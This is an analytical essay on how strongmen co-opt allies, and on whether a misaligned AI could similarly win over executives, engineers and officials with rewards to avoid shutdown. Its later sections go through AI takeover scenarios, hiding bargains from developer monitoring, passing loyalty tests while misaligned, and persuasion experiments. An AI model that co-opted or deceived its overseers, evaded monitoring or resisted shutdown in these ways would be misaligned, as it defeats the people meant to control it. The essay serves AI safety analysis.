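Scholars who think the court defers to Trump note that in 2025 it granted most of his administration's emergency requests, often with little explanation, after lower courts had found the policies probably illegal. They also cite the timing of the immunity case. In December 2023 the court refused a prosecutor's request to hear the case immediately, and by the time it ruled there was little chance of a trial before the election. Just Security's *The Spirit of Liberty* (2026), a lecture by the director of a free-speech institute at Columbia University, says that courts,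 "the lower courts at least", have proved ready to stand up to Trump. He gave the lecture three weeks before the tariff ruling.

Scholars who see ordinary legal disagreement in these rulings reply that the government chooses which defeats to appeal. If it loses 100 cases, appeals the 20 strongest to the Supreme Court and wins 16, its success rate there is 80 percent, but 84 of the 100 defeats still stand. They add that the conservative justices believed in strong presidential control of the executive branch long before Trump's second term.

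The test suggested for Marin was how she ruled when the other side governed, and it gives this reply some support. In 2021, when Joe Biden was president, the conservative majority held that presidents could dismiss the head of a housing finance agency at will. Biden dismissed Trump's appointee the same day.

The test is less conclusive for emergency economic powers. In 2023 all six conservatives struck down Biden's plan to cancel student debt, saying that Congress had not clearly authorised it. In 2026 three of them voted against Trump's tariffs on similar grounds, while the other three voted to uphold them. The three liberals voted for Biden's plan and against the tariffs. Both the liberals and the conservatives who supported the tariffs gave legal reasons for treating the cases differently. Their votes could be read as loyalty, but then loyalty affected both sides. The three conservatives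 who voted against both presidents decided the result.

It is harder to test whether judges give way because they fear the leader will defy them. The April 2025 order on the deported man set no deadline, and the government did not bring him back until June, when it also charged him with a crime. The justices may have chosen mild wording out of respect for the president's control of foreign affairs, or because they thought he might ignore a blunter order.

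## Do the allies get what they were promised, and when do they leave?

Many of the rewards a leader offers his allies come later, such as a promotion next spring or a say in how he governs. Their help makes him stronger, and the stronger he is, the less he risks by breaking his word. This is a commitment problem, which means that it is hard to trust a promise when the person making it will later have the power and the motive to break it. Montesinos dealt with it by paying cash every month, but a share of power is harder to hand over in instalments.

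### What it costs to keep an ally quiet

*Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* (2009), by the political scientist Milan Svolik, models how a dictator shares power with his ruling coalition. The dictator can use his position to take more power at the coalition's expense, and the coalition tries to deter him by threatening a coup. An elected leader's allies rarely command troops, but they can still vote against him, pay his rivals or publish what they know.

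Suppose an ally gains 15 if he tries to remove the leader and succeeds, and loses 5 if he tries and fails. If his chance of success is *s*, trying is worth

15*s* − 5(1 − *s*) = 20*s* − 5,

and the leader has to pay him at least that much to keep him quiet. At the start *s* is 0.75, so the ally can expect 10 next year. This year the leader wants his help with a law that weakens the courts. He offers 6 at once and promises that next year's 10 is safe. But the law also lowers *s* to 0.3, and 20 × 0.3 − 5 is only 1. Next year the leader pays 1, and the ally has no better option than to take it. He ends up with 7 in total, when refusing would have left him with 10.

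An ally who foresaw this would demand more than 9 in advance, but he might also knowingly accept the 6. If the leader can pass the law with someone else's vote, *s* will fall to 0.3 whatever this ally does, so he ends up with 7 if he helps and only 1 if he refuses. If every ally reasons this way, their combined help makes the leader safe from all of them.

Once *s* falls to a quarter, the leader can stop paying the allies. Svolik calls a dictatorship "established" when the allies' threat has lost its force in this way, and "contested" while it still has some. Dictators tend to move from contested to established in small steps, because allies see only part of what the dictator is doing and no single step seems worth the risk of a coup. Some allies do act in time. According to Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), insiders removed about two thirds of the dictators who lost power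 unconstitutionally between 1946 and 2008, though that figure leaves out dictators whose allies never dared to try.

Boix and Svolik (2009) argue that parties, committees and parliaments can make power-sharing last even in a dictatorship. Allies who meet regularly can check what the ruler is doing and respond together. An aggrandizer's allies often help him weaken these bodies, which are their best means of holding him to his promises.

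### Who lost and who profited

Hitler's political allies lost most of what they had bargained for within months. The Centre Party expected a letter confirming his promises before it voted for the Enabling Act. The letter never came, and the party dissolved itself in July 1933. Alfred Hugenberg, who led the conservative party in Hitler's coalition, had taken charge of two economic ministries. He resigned in June, and his party dissolved too.

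Papen lasted a year longer. In June 1934 he gave a speech at Marburg that criticised the regime's terror and its control of the press. Within two weeks Hitler's men had murdered Edgar Jung, who wrote the speech, and Herbert von Bose, Papen's press chief. They also murdered Papen's old rival Schleicher and held Papen under house arrest. That summer Papen gave up the vice-chancellorship and agreed to become Hitler's envoy to Vienna. He never got the control he had expected, but he was still serving the regime in 1944, as ambassador to Turkey.

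Some industrialists did far better. Friedrich Flick, a steel magnate who had given the Nazis money, grew much richer through rearmament and by buying Jewish-owned companies cheaply. An American court at Nuremberg sentenced him to seven years in prison for crimes that included using forced labour. He was free by 1950 and soon became one of the richest men in West Germany. But Fritz Thyssen, another steel magnate and a much earlier donor, opposed the war in 1939 and fled. The regime seized his fortune, and he spent most of the war in custody.

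The politicians and the industrialists may have fared differently partly because Hitler needed the industrialists for longer. He needed the Centre's votes once, to pass a law that made later votes unnecessary, but he needed steel every year. Even so, Thyssen's case shows that Hitler needed the mills more than he needed their owner.

In Russia, staying out of politics did not always protect an owner. Vladimir Yevtushenkov had been on good terms with the Kremlin when prosecutors accused him of money laundering in 2014 and put him under house arrest. A court gave his oil company, Bashneft, to the state, and he was free by the end of the year. Prosecutors later dropped the case, but he didn't get Bashneft back. Arkady Rotenberg, Putin's former judo partner, made a fortune from state contracts, including one for the bridge to Crimea. Their friendship surely helped him, but a contractor who depends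 on the state is also a reliable ally.

In *Business deserts politics under weak institutions*, Grigoriev and Zhirkov followed the political connections of Russia's richest businesspeople from 2003 to 2010. As the autocracy took shape, political engagement stopped benefiting these businesspeople and they withdrew from politics, even though one would expect owners to invest in connections when courts can't protect their property.

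### Why business allies rarely turn on the leader

We can't tell from famous cases how the average ally fares. Larger studies find that connected firms earn higher profits but also run a greater risk of nationalisation and forced changes of ownership. Sinanoglu (2025), in *Autocrats and their business allies*, asks why owners who face such risks so seldom join the opposition. In 2022 the business elite opposed the government in only 30 percent of electoral autocracies, which hold multiparty elections that aren't free and fair. It had actively mobilised in only five countries.

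Sinanoglu argues that an ally's past dealings with the leader weaken the ally's threat to leave. The more of his income comes from the leader, the more he loses by leaving. The dealings are also often corrupt, so the leader can prosecute the ally for something he really did. Voters will probably cheer the prosecution, and opposition parties won't want to be seen with the ally.

Sinanoglu models this as a game. In a debt crisis, the leader tries to shift a cost of 1 onto an ally, who can pay or object. If the ally objects and the leader doesn't back down, the ally can give in and lose 1 + *k*, where *k* is the penalty for objecting. If he fights instead, he loses *r* × *c*, where *c* is how deeply he is involved with the leader and *r* is how much a fight would hurt him per unit of involvement.

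Let *k* be 0.5 and *r* be 0.4. An ally with *c* = 1 loses 0.4 by fighting and 1.5 by giving in, so his objection is a credible threat. An ally with *c* = 5 would lose 2 by fighting, so he would give in if the leader held firm. The leader can work this out too, so the ally does best to accept the loss of 1 without objecting.

A close ally also knows more of the leader's secrets, so a fight with him does the leader more harm. But when the public hates tycoons, the leader loses popularity by conceding to one and gains it by cracking down. In the model, this usually leaves the leader in the stronger bargaining position.

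Sinanoglu tested the argument with expert ratings of 76 countries from 1992 to 2019, measuring co-optation by how routinely the executive traded favours for bribes. When that measure was one standard deviation higher, the odds of business opposition were 55 to 70 percent lower. The business elite was in opposition in 15 percent of the country-years, and a drop of that size would lower the probability from 15 percent to between 5 and 7 percent. Government control of the media accounted for part of the effect, perhaps because pro-government outlets can blame the tycoons for hard times.

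The ratings describe whole countries, so they can't show that the most heavily involved owners are the ones who stay. A leader whom business already supports may also have more owners to trade favours with. In linear models that used a finer scale of opposition, the link between co-optation and opposition mostly disappeared, although the link between co-optation and support remained.

An owner who leaves anyway can lose companies without unseating the leader, as Simicska did after he broke with Orbán. His outlets published stories about corruption, but Orbán still won the 2018 election by a landslide. Opposition parties kept their distance from Simicska and denied that he was funding them. He lost his media companies, and his construction firm was banned from public contracts.

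In a 1994 interview, long before he had tycoons of his own, Orbán criticised an earlier prime minister, József Antall, for not picking eight or ten businessmen and helping them become the country's leading tycoons. Orbán said that no tycoon had stuck with Antall during the election campaign, and that closer ties could have prevented this.

Compromising information can also tie politicians to a leader. In *Corruption and Co-Optation in Autocracy*, Szakonyi used financial disclosures and found that about a quarter of the deputies in Russia's lower house, the Duma, had substantial hidden wealth. These deputies were absent more often, and those in the opposition supported the regime more readily than their colleagues did.

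### What made insiders leave

Allies are more likely to leave when they doubt that the leader will still be in power to reward them. Earlier research that Sinanoglu summarises found more defections where a regime had lost popularity and where few institutions limited its leader. Argentine judges likewise turned on failing governments. But the insider who did Orbán the most harm left while Fidesz still looked secure.

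Péter Magyar held well-paid posts in state-owned companies. As justice minister, his former wife, Judit Varga, had countersigned the pardon that led President Novák to resign in February 2024. Varga withdrew from public life the same day. Within hours, Magyar announced that he was giving up his posts, and wrote that he did not want to belong to a system whose real leaders hid behind women's skirts. In March he released a recording he had made of Varga describing how officials had tampered with evidence in a bribery case. She said he had put her under duress.

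Magyar said he left because Orbán had let two loyal women take the blame. Other insiders could infer that their own loyalty might not protect them either. Magyar may also have had personal motives. He and Varga had divorced the year before, and his career had stalled, so he had less to lose by leaving than a minister or a major contractor would have had.

Both Simicska and Magyar told the public what they knew, but only Magyar brought Orbán down. Sinanoglu's argument explains part of the difference. Magyar had lived off state jobs, but he hadn't become a billionaire on state contracts, and he took over a small party, Tisza, instead of asking the old opposition to accept him. He was also lucky that the economy was much weaker than in 2018. Very few senior Fidesz politicians followed him before the election, so the party's leadership did not collapse from within.

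The Brazilian case involved organisations more than individuals. Just Security's *Big Tents and Collective Action Can Defeat Authoritarianism* recounts that in August 2022, two months before the presidential election, more than 100 businesses, unions, universities and civic groups published a letter in the main newspapers defending democracy. São Paulo's federation of industries organised it, and the banks' association signed. The letter didn't mention Bolsonaro, but everyone understood it was about him, because he had just told foreign ambassadors that Brazil's voting machines could not be trusted.

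Many business owners had supported Bolsonaro in 2018 because they wanted lower taxes and less regulation. By 2022 some feared that a disputed election would be bad for business, and others worried that the destruction of the Amazon was putting off foreign investors. Polls also showed Lula well ahead, which made signing safer. A year earlier the federation had postponed a milder statement after two state-owned banks threatened to leave the banks' association over it.

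But the federation had also changed presidents in between, from an ally of Bolsonaro to the son of Lula's former vice-president. So the apparent shift was partly one faction replacing another rather than business leaders changing their minds. Some owners stayed with Bolsonaro. That same August, police searched the homes of eight businessmen who belonged to a private chat group in which members had discussed a coup.

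Truthdig's *Global Lessons on Rebuilding American Democracy*, an article that researchers on authoritarian regimes wrote after the 2026 midterms, credits Brazilian businesses with helping to defeat Bolsonaro. He lost by less than two percentage points, so many things could have made the difference, and nobody can show that the letter did. The article also describes how the head of the South Texas Builders Association, who had voted for Trump three times, attacked his administration over immigration raids. Big companies mostly complained in private.

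### Hungary's favoured owners since the election

Orbán's officials have so far had more trouble than his richest friend. Magyar's government set up a National Asset Recovery and Protection Office, which can investigate and prosecute the misuse of public money. In October police arrested György Matolcsy, the former central bank governor, in a case about a bank foundation that had received some $818 million in public assets.

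In November the office announced that it had found about $19.5 million in cash, some of it buried in forests (Los Angeles Times' *Hungarian authorities recover $19.5 million in cash during investigation into Orban-era minister* (2026)). The office was investigating Miklós Seszták, a former development minister it suspects of taking more than $37 million in bribes and kickbacks. Police detained Orbán's younger brother the same week in a separate case. On 4 December the head of the office warned that nobody was immune (Euronews' *Ungarn* (2026)).

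Orbán calls the investigations "tyranny", and Fidesz describes the arrested former ministers as political prisoners, according to Vesti.bg's *Унгария конфискува активи на бивш министър за 9 милиарда форинта*. The buried money makes that description harder to believe in Seszták's case, but the accusations against the former ministers are still unproven.

The new government is also reviewing recent state contracts. Novinky's *Orbánův oligarcha Lőrinc Mészáros musel vrátit státu 150 milionů* (2026) reported that by August Mészáros, the gas fitter turned contractor, had had to return the equivalent of 150 million Czech crowns to the state. It put his fortune at 107 billion crowns, so he had returned about one seven-hundredth of it. Magyar told the Associated Press in October that he could feel people's impatience, but that building a state under the rule of law takes time (Arab News' *Hungary’s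 Magyar vows accountability for Orbán era while holding firm on migration*). If Mészáros keeps most of his money, he will have profited greatly from his bargain with Orbán, even though Orbán lost.

### How much difference does a mass movement make?

Truthdig's article puts the chance of stopping democratic backsliding at about 7.5 percent when people rely only on institutional channels such as lawsuits, legislation and voting, and at about 53 percent when there is broad civil resistance, meaning protests, strikes and boycotts by many different groups. The article doesn't cite a study for these figures, but Just Security attributes almost the same ones, 7.5 and 51.7 percent, to the political scientists Jonathan Pinckney and Claire Trilling.

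Pinckney and Trilling (2025), in *Breaking Down Pillars of Support for Democratic Backsliding*, studied a random sample of periods of backsliding. They recorded the actions of resistance campaigns and of four "pillars of support", which are groups whose cooperation keeps a government in power. Civil resistance was associated with more success in protecting democracy, though less than such campaigns have had against full autocracies. Activists were best able to change a pillar's loyalty through quiet diplomacy and relationship-building. Once a group had changed sides, refusing to cooperate was a particularly effective tactic.

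A random sample is a strength in a field that mostly studies famous cases, but researchers can't assign mass movements at random. Movements are probably more likely to form where the leader is unpopular or where unions and churches are strong, and democracy would have had a better chance in those places even without a movement. The 7.5 percent figure may also rest on very few successes. If 40 of the periods had no movement, for instance, it would represent three successes, and two more would raise it to 12.5 percent.

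Movements usually work alongside courts and elections, so the higher figure is for the combination rather than for protest alone. A researcher could reasonably put Hungary in either group, because Orbán lost an election, which is an institutional channel, after two years of mass rallies.

Other studies find a larger role for institutions. One published by FES, a German political foundation, covers 28 cases since 2000 and finds that resistance by judges is the strongest single predictor of whether an attack on democracy is blocked. *Effective Strategies to Resist Democratic Backsliding* (2025) finds that institutional resistance works mainly when the ruling party lacks a legislative majority, and hardly at all when it has a supermajority. These results can all be true, because a court may block one law without stopping the leader who proposed it. Lasting recovery is rare by any route. *Alarm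 or Caution?* (Somer and McCoy, 2026) finds that only four of the 25 countries that have gone through backsliding since 1990 have reversed it.

Truthdig's article also reports research on thousands of businesses, unions, security forces and religious groups in dictatorships and backsliding democracies since the Cold War. Groups were more likely to stop complying where protest was broad and where they had dense social ties to the opposition. The explanation is that people find it harder to dismiss a friend or colleague than protesters who are unlike them. In Tunisia, the dictator, Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, had co-opted the national trade union, but its local offices hosted protest meetings and pushed the leadership to join the revolution. The article gives no figures for the effect of social ties, and groups with friends in the opposition may have been less loyal to begin with.

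Ties also let the opposition make promises. In Serbia in 2000, student activists and opposition politicians met quietly with police and army leaders for ten days before a day of mass protest against President Slobodan Milošević. They promised the commanders safety if he fell, and almost all the units stood aside. The commanders had to trust people who would soon have the power to break their word, much as Hitler's allies had trusted him.

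Hungary's new government had promised voters something quite different. Insiders in other countries can see the arrests in Budapest and may conclude that they are safer keeping their leader in power. Prosecutors could weaken that motive by being more lenient with people who leave early and testify than with those who stay to the end.

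## Could an AI win over influential people with rewards?

Elected strongmen couldn't at first rule without gatekeepers. A misaligned AI could be in a similar position while its developers can still switch it off and it depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs. The hypothesis is that offers of money, advice, status or success, made openly or through a human intermediary, would gain such an AI the help or silence of people who could stop it.

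The influential people might include an executive who decides whether to keep a model running, an engineer who reads its logs, or a minister who can close a data centre. Giving them a benefit counts as co-optation only if the benefit depends on what they do for the AI. This excludes simply lying to the engineer, which is deception, and giving everyone the same good advice, which is part of the AI's job. Words like "offer" here describe what the system does and don't imply that it has feelings.

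### Arguments for parts of the hypothesis

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, describes a scenario close to this one, in which an AI far more capable than people aims to preserve itself. The AI would first plan and gather resources, then gain influence by manipulating public opinion, bribing people and hacking, and finally disempower humanity. Until robots are as dexterous and common as humans, it would need people to act for it in the physical world. Where power is concentrated, influencing the leaders would be enough, because they can influence everyone below them. For example, a dictator might do what the AI wanted in exchange for technological or political advantages.

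Bengio and colleagues rely heavily on superhuman persuasion, which they compare to an adult talking a child into something harmful. But a dictator who isn't as easily led as a child may still accept an AI's offer of better weapons because he wants them. The argument about rewards could therefore hold even if no AI ever became superhumanly persuasive.

Daniel Kokotajlo made a historical argument in a 2020 post, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. For the final assault on the Aztec capital two years later, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies. Francisco Pizarro arrived in Peru with 168 soldiers. He got close to the Inca emperor by promising peace, useful information and gifts, then took him hostage. Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually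 with about a thousand European soldiers, and he too depended on local allies.

Kokotajlo concludes that an AI might only need to be somewhat better than its opponents at technology, strategy and diplomacy. He suggests picturing "humans vs. humans-with-AI-advisers", in which the advisers somehow end up as the real rulers. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he calls military takeover "a diplomatic process" in which each victory brings allies for the next battle.

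The comparison has weaknesses, and Kokotajlo admits several of them. He is not a historian, and he writes that the cases prove nothing about AI. Asked about conquistadors who failed, he mentioned perhaps a dozen parties that found little and starved, and said he didn't know the full answer for the rest of the world. Critics also think smallpox explains much of what happened in Mexico and Peru. Kokotajlo replies that disease played no part in Afonso's success, but Afonso took ports rather than whole empires. The cases do show that an outsider with few troops can find allies among people who already resent their rulers. Tlaxcala, the city that sheltered Cortés after a defeat, had been thinking about rebelling before he allied with it. An AI might likewise find its most willing partners among companies or governments desperate to beat a rival.

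An AI might also seek support from the public instead of a few powerful people. Suppose it can change beliefs on a large scale but can't seize factories or data centres without a serious risk that someone will notice and shut it down. A few friendly executives would give it poor protection, because they could fall out or a government could overrule them. Millions of people who relied on it for work or company would be harder to overrule. This argument only holds if AI progress stalls for some time at a level where a system can sway a population but can't manage without it. A mass movement would also attract far more attention than a private bargain.

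*How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes a future in which bribed executives would play a smaller part. AI systems run factories and investment firms and write most code, and few people understand what is going on, so other AIs do most of the monitoring. If one AI misbehaved, the others would oppose it or alert people, so the danger is that many misbehave at once. Christiano compares this to a revolt or a coup, in which each AI behaves well as long as it expects the others to, and joins in once it expects them to succeed. A war could set this off by making it harder for people to notice and respond.

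This is the assurance problem again, with AIs in place of the ten deputies. Christiano calls his conclusions speculative and puts their likelihood at "tens of percent". He doesn't argue that AIs would reward or recruit anyone. But if he is right about who will do the monitoring, fewer people's help or silence will be worth rewarding as AI spreads.

### The company head who thinks the AI is his

In AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, a human gives the orders. The story is set in 2027 and 2028 at a fictional company called OpenBrain. Its chief executive fears the government will push him aside, so he has the company's AI secretly train later models to serve him personally. A few submissive employees give him the access he needs because they think he is investigating a security threat.

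The government then sets up an oversight committee. Some of its members consider taking more power for themselves, but the AI talks them out of it by exaggerating the risks. The heads of rival companies are suspicious and win the right to have their own AIs examine OpenBrain's. The AI passes their tests, and officials dismiss the rivals' doubts as envy. The AI writes speeches and gives advice to anyone who asks, but it does better work for the chief executive and his allies. One of those allies wins the 2028 presidential election, and the chief executive rules through him.

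Hardly anyone in the story knowingly helps the AI in return for a reward. The employees don't know what they are assisting, the committee members are frightened, and the officials trust the tests. The allies do get a reward, but they may not know that the AI is treating them better than other people. The AI mostly relies on deception, so the story gives only limited support to the idea that an AI would win people over with rewards, as Montesinos did.

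It also assumes that the AI has the goals its developers gave it, that nobody can reliably check those goals, that one company is far ahead, and that its chief executive wants power badly enough to seize it. The AI Futures Project acknowledges a tension between the first two assumptions and thinks the first may well be false. Its team members' guesses at the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator, provided that AI doesn't take over by itself, range from 2 to 20 percent, which suggests that they are rough.

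If the first assumption is false, the story becomes an example of the hypothesis. The AI Futures Project points out that a loyal AI helping the chief executive and a misaligned AI exploiting him "look basically identical from the outside". Thinking the AI was his accomplice, he would have switched off the monitoring in return for power that he wouldn't keep, which would make him the gatekeeper the AI had co-opted.

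### What could an AI pay with?

Strongmen mostly rewarded their allies with public money, but an AI has no treasury and cannot legally own property. Bengio and colleagues suggest that it could steal money by hacking, but victims of theft tend to look for the thief. An AI is therefore much less able than a politician in office to offer cash, contracts and official posts, unless a human partner supplies them.

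An AI is better placed to offer advice than bribes, because it can draft another speech or check another investment at very little cost. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that a leader with exclusive access to highly capable AI could use it to win elections, form alliances and find legal loopholes. An ambitious official might value this help more than a bribe, which she would have to hide.

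A reward gives an AI leverage over a minister only if the AI can withhold something she can't get elsewhere. Suppose its help is worth 100 a year to her, and a competing company's AI would give her help worth 95. She would lose only 5 by switching. If the competitor's help were worth 40, she would lose 60. The AI's leverage therefore depends on how far ahead of its competitors it is, which is one reason Forethought wants developers to share powerful capabilities with several independent groups.

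The minister also has to understand that the reward depends on her vote. If an AI quietly gave her better advice after a helpful vote, her career might improve without her ever connecting the advice to the vote. The AI would have strengthened a friendly politician without giving her an added reason to vote its way next time.

An AI should be able to find out what people want more easily than a politician can. Vladimiro Montesinos, Peru's intelligence chief under Fujimori, tapped phones but still had to haggle over bribes. An assistant that reads someone's messages and drafts her replies could learn about her debts, ambitions and quarrels through its ordinary work, and do this for thousands of people at once. Developers can limit this advantage by keeping each user's information separate. Knowing that an official wants a promotion also doesn't show whether she would break the law to get one.

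### Whose agreement would it need?

Being able to sway many people doesn't mean an AI can persuade a particular person. If a message persuades 10 percent of undecided voters, it could swing a close election. But if the AI needs one regulator's support, the same message has only about a 10 percent chance of persuading her. She may also be harder to persuade than the average reader, since she can consult lawyers and colleagues and has probably had practice at saying no.

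The AI would have better odds if it could choose among many people, as Montesinos could in Congress. Suppose a company has five executives, and each has a 20 percent chance of accepting an offer, whatever the others do. If any one of them can give the AI what it needs, its chance of success is

1 − 0.8⁵ = 67 percent.

If all five must agree, its chance is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. The executives are equally easy to persuade in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the company's rules.

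A dictatorship is closer to the first case, because one person's decision can be enough. In a democracy with working courts and a free press, an AI would have to win over or silence people in several institutions. But the figure of 1 in 3,000 is too low, because it is based on the executives deciding independently. As with the ten deputies, one person's acceptance can make the next person more likely to accept.

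A politician in office usually has a big advantage in winning over influential people. He has his own party's votes, and he can replace some of the people who refuse him, as Bukele replaced El Salvador's judges. An AI can't appoint anyone without a human ally, so it is at a disadvantage unless a single person can decide the matter.

An AI may have an advantage that no strongman has had, since most of the elites it needs to win over could be relying on it for advice. Forethought describes a scenario in which most of a country's officers use the same AI for strategic advice. Plotters hack it and make it tell every officer that a coup already has broad support, so each one thinks resistance is hopeless. People direct the AI in this scenario, but a misaligned AI in the same position could mislead the officers on its own. Forethought recommends that armed forces use several independent AI providers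 when they develop military systems, and the same precaution would make sense for advice.

### Keeping promises and secrets

An ally has little reason to trust an AI's promise of a large reward in ten years. No court would enforce it, and the developer might retrain or replace the AI before the reward was due. But an AI can deliver small rewards more easily than a politician can, because it can give advice every day. These regular rewards would resemble Montesinos's monthly payments.

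The bigger difficulty is that an AI would have no obvious reason to keep rewarding people it no longer needs. In the example based on Svolik's model, the ally lost his leverage by helping the leader. An AI's allies could lose theirs even without helping it, because its developers might keep making it more capable.

Cortés's allies had a similar experience when the Spanish eventually broke their treaties and took control of the region. But in the online discussion of Kokotajlo's talk, one participant pointed out that the Tlaxcalans kept a favoured status after the conquest, and that the Spanish kept working through local elites because the Spanish at first didn't speak the local languages. The Spanish therefore had a reason to treat some allies well while they still needed them, but an AI that could automate its allies' work would not.

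Allies who foresaw this would ask for all their rewards in advance or refuse to help. Some might still accept promises, for the same reasons that tempted the allies of human leaders. An AI with enormous resources might also keep its promises because doing so would use so little of what it had, but nobody could force it to. Its large promises would therefore be less credible than those of a politician whose allies can still vote against him.

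Some researchers want humans to offer deals to AIs instead. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* argues that deals with early misaligned AIs could help prevent takeover attempts by more dangerous ones built later. In Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, the law professor Peter Salib points out that an AI with no cooperative options can only act uncooperatively. If he is right, an AI that could gain something openly would have less reason to buy allies in secret, and might even report another AI that tried. It is unclear whether current systems have goals coherent enough to bargain over. Humans also face the same problem of making credible promises. According to *notes on cooperating with unaligned ais*, a company can't come close to guaranteeing what it promises an AI in the long term.

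Keeping the bargain secret would also be hard. Two politicians can talk privately, but an AI's words pass through computers that its developer can monitor. Anyone who refuses an offer may also report it. If half the people the AI approaches refuse, and one in five of those who refuse tells someone, each approach has a 10 percent chance of exposing the AI. Its chance of making ten approaches without exposure is then only 35 percent. Bengio and colleagues accept that a failed attempt at persuasion could reveal part of a plan, but they add that an AI might take the risk if it expected its developers to shut it down or replace it. A human intermediary could hide the AI's role, but would be another person who could reveal the plan.

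However, useful advice doesn't look like a bribe, because people built the system to give it. Training can also make a dishonest system more careful. Christiano explains that if developers penalise an AI whenever they catch it misbehaving, it may learn to behave, or to misbehave only when they are unlikely to catch it. He doesn't know which is more likely.

In the OpenBrain story, the secret was safe because the chief executive had switched off the monitors. Hiding a bargain is harder for an AI than for a politician while someone independent checks the AI's activity, but it may be easier if the person in charge of checking is on the AI's side. Forethought therefore recommends security that even senior executives can't get around.

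### Why someone might think the AI was under control

Franz von Papen expected to control Hitler, and an AI's human partner would seem to have much better grounds for the same confidence. The AI has no party or militia, and the partner may believe he can turn it off whenever he likes. He may not even see it as a partner, because his company built it. An AI is therefore better placed than almost any politician to seem controllable.

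*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) shows how this confidence could be misplaced. It describes AIs that convince people it is safe to deploy them widely, then use the positions they gain to take power from humans. Each new deployment might look harmless to the people approving it, even as the system became harder to shut down.

Testing the AI first helps only if the test can tell a loyal system from a misaligned one. Suppose an executive, like the party leader weighing an alliance, needs to be more than two thirds sure of keeping control, and is 60 percent sure that his AI is loyal. He runs a test that a loyal AI always passes. If a misaligned AI would pass half the time, a pass should raise his confidence to

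0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 75 percent,

which is high enough. If a misaligned AI would always pass too, his confidence should stay at 60 percent and he should refuse. The OpenBrain executive is in the second position if his AI is good enough to fool its examiners. An impressive series of passed tests would tell him nothing, though he might find it very comforting.

Visible misbehaviour by an AI would make people more careful. Forethought thinks few would attempt a coup with an AI that was obviously misaligned, and the AI Futures Project hopes that the fear of being exploited will deter ambitious executives. But German conservatives decided they could manage Hitler after he had already led a failed coup, which gives some reason to doubt that visible warning signs would be enough.

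### Would it need allies at all?

The strongest objection to the hypothesis is that a sufficiently capable AI could do without human helpers. Forethought argues that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, and that power is spread through society because these people can refuse to obey. AI systems that did the same jobs could remove this limit on a ruler's power. A human ruler who took power with their help could later replace even his closest allies with machines. A misaligned AI that controlled those machines wouldn't need the ruler either. Forethought expects that a coup carried out with a secretly misaligned AI might succeed until the AI took power for itself.

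This objection limits the hypothesis to the period before machines can do most of the necessary work. That period could still matter, because an army has to buy autonomous weapons and a government has to put AI into its offices before either can depend on them. Gatekeepers make those decisions, and an AI could try to influence them. The length of the period depends on how fast AI and robotics progress, which nobody can predict with much confidence.

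Even then, an AI that won over a few gatekeepers would still be far from controlling a country. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an argument for catastrophe can't rest on concentrated power alone. It also has to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correcting it fail. A board can dismiss a co-opted executive, and a new government can reverse a bad decision. Orbán lost an election despite having friendly owners, friendly media and a large majority. This is the weakest part of the hypothesis, because bribing one executive doesn't explain why everyone else would fail to act.

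Gatekeepers might also hand over control without any AI trying to win them over. Jan Kulveit and his co-authors argued this in 2025, calling it "gradual disempowerment". Companies and governments have had to take account of people partly because they needed people's work, taxes and cooperation. If AI can replace much of what people contribute, those institutions may have less reason to serve them. A company could automate to keep up with its competitors and a ministry to save money, and each might profit from the decision.

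Whether a benefit is co-optation or an ordinary market gain depends on whether it comes from the AI's own conduct. An owner who cuts costs with software that any of five suppliers could provide is responding to the market, and could switch to another supplier if one AI were shut down. An AI that gives useful help only to executives who vote to keep it running is rewarding them for their support, and that arrangement would end if the AI were shut down.

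## What do experiments and incidents show about AI influence on people?

There is better evidence on whether an AI can change people's minds than on whether it can co-opt them, which means winning their support by offering them a benefit. A co-opted official may go along while still disagreeing. But whoever makes an offer also has to argue for it, so the persuasion experiments are a reasonable place to start.

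### Debate champions and fundraisers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, that tested whether AI models were more persuasive than skilled humans. The 6,923 participants, recruited online, held almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. Nobody told the participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated.

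| Human persuaders | How many | Points by which they shifted opinion | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Most later came back for coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations, but they still lost.

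The AI seems to have won by writing more in less time. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The persuaders who made the largest number of checkable claims changed the most minds, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. But the researchers had told the models to rely on information, so these results don't show how well an AI would do by appealing to someone's debts or ambitions.

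The fourth experiment used real money. Participants talked to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, people who talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more on average, and people who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more.

Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither the AI nor the humans had a detectable effect on a new donation. A single conversation would do little to keep a minister loyal for a year. An assistant that talks to her every day might do more, but the experiments didn't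 test repeated conversations on the same subject.

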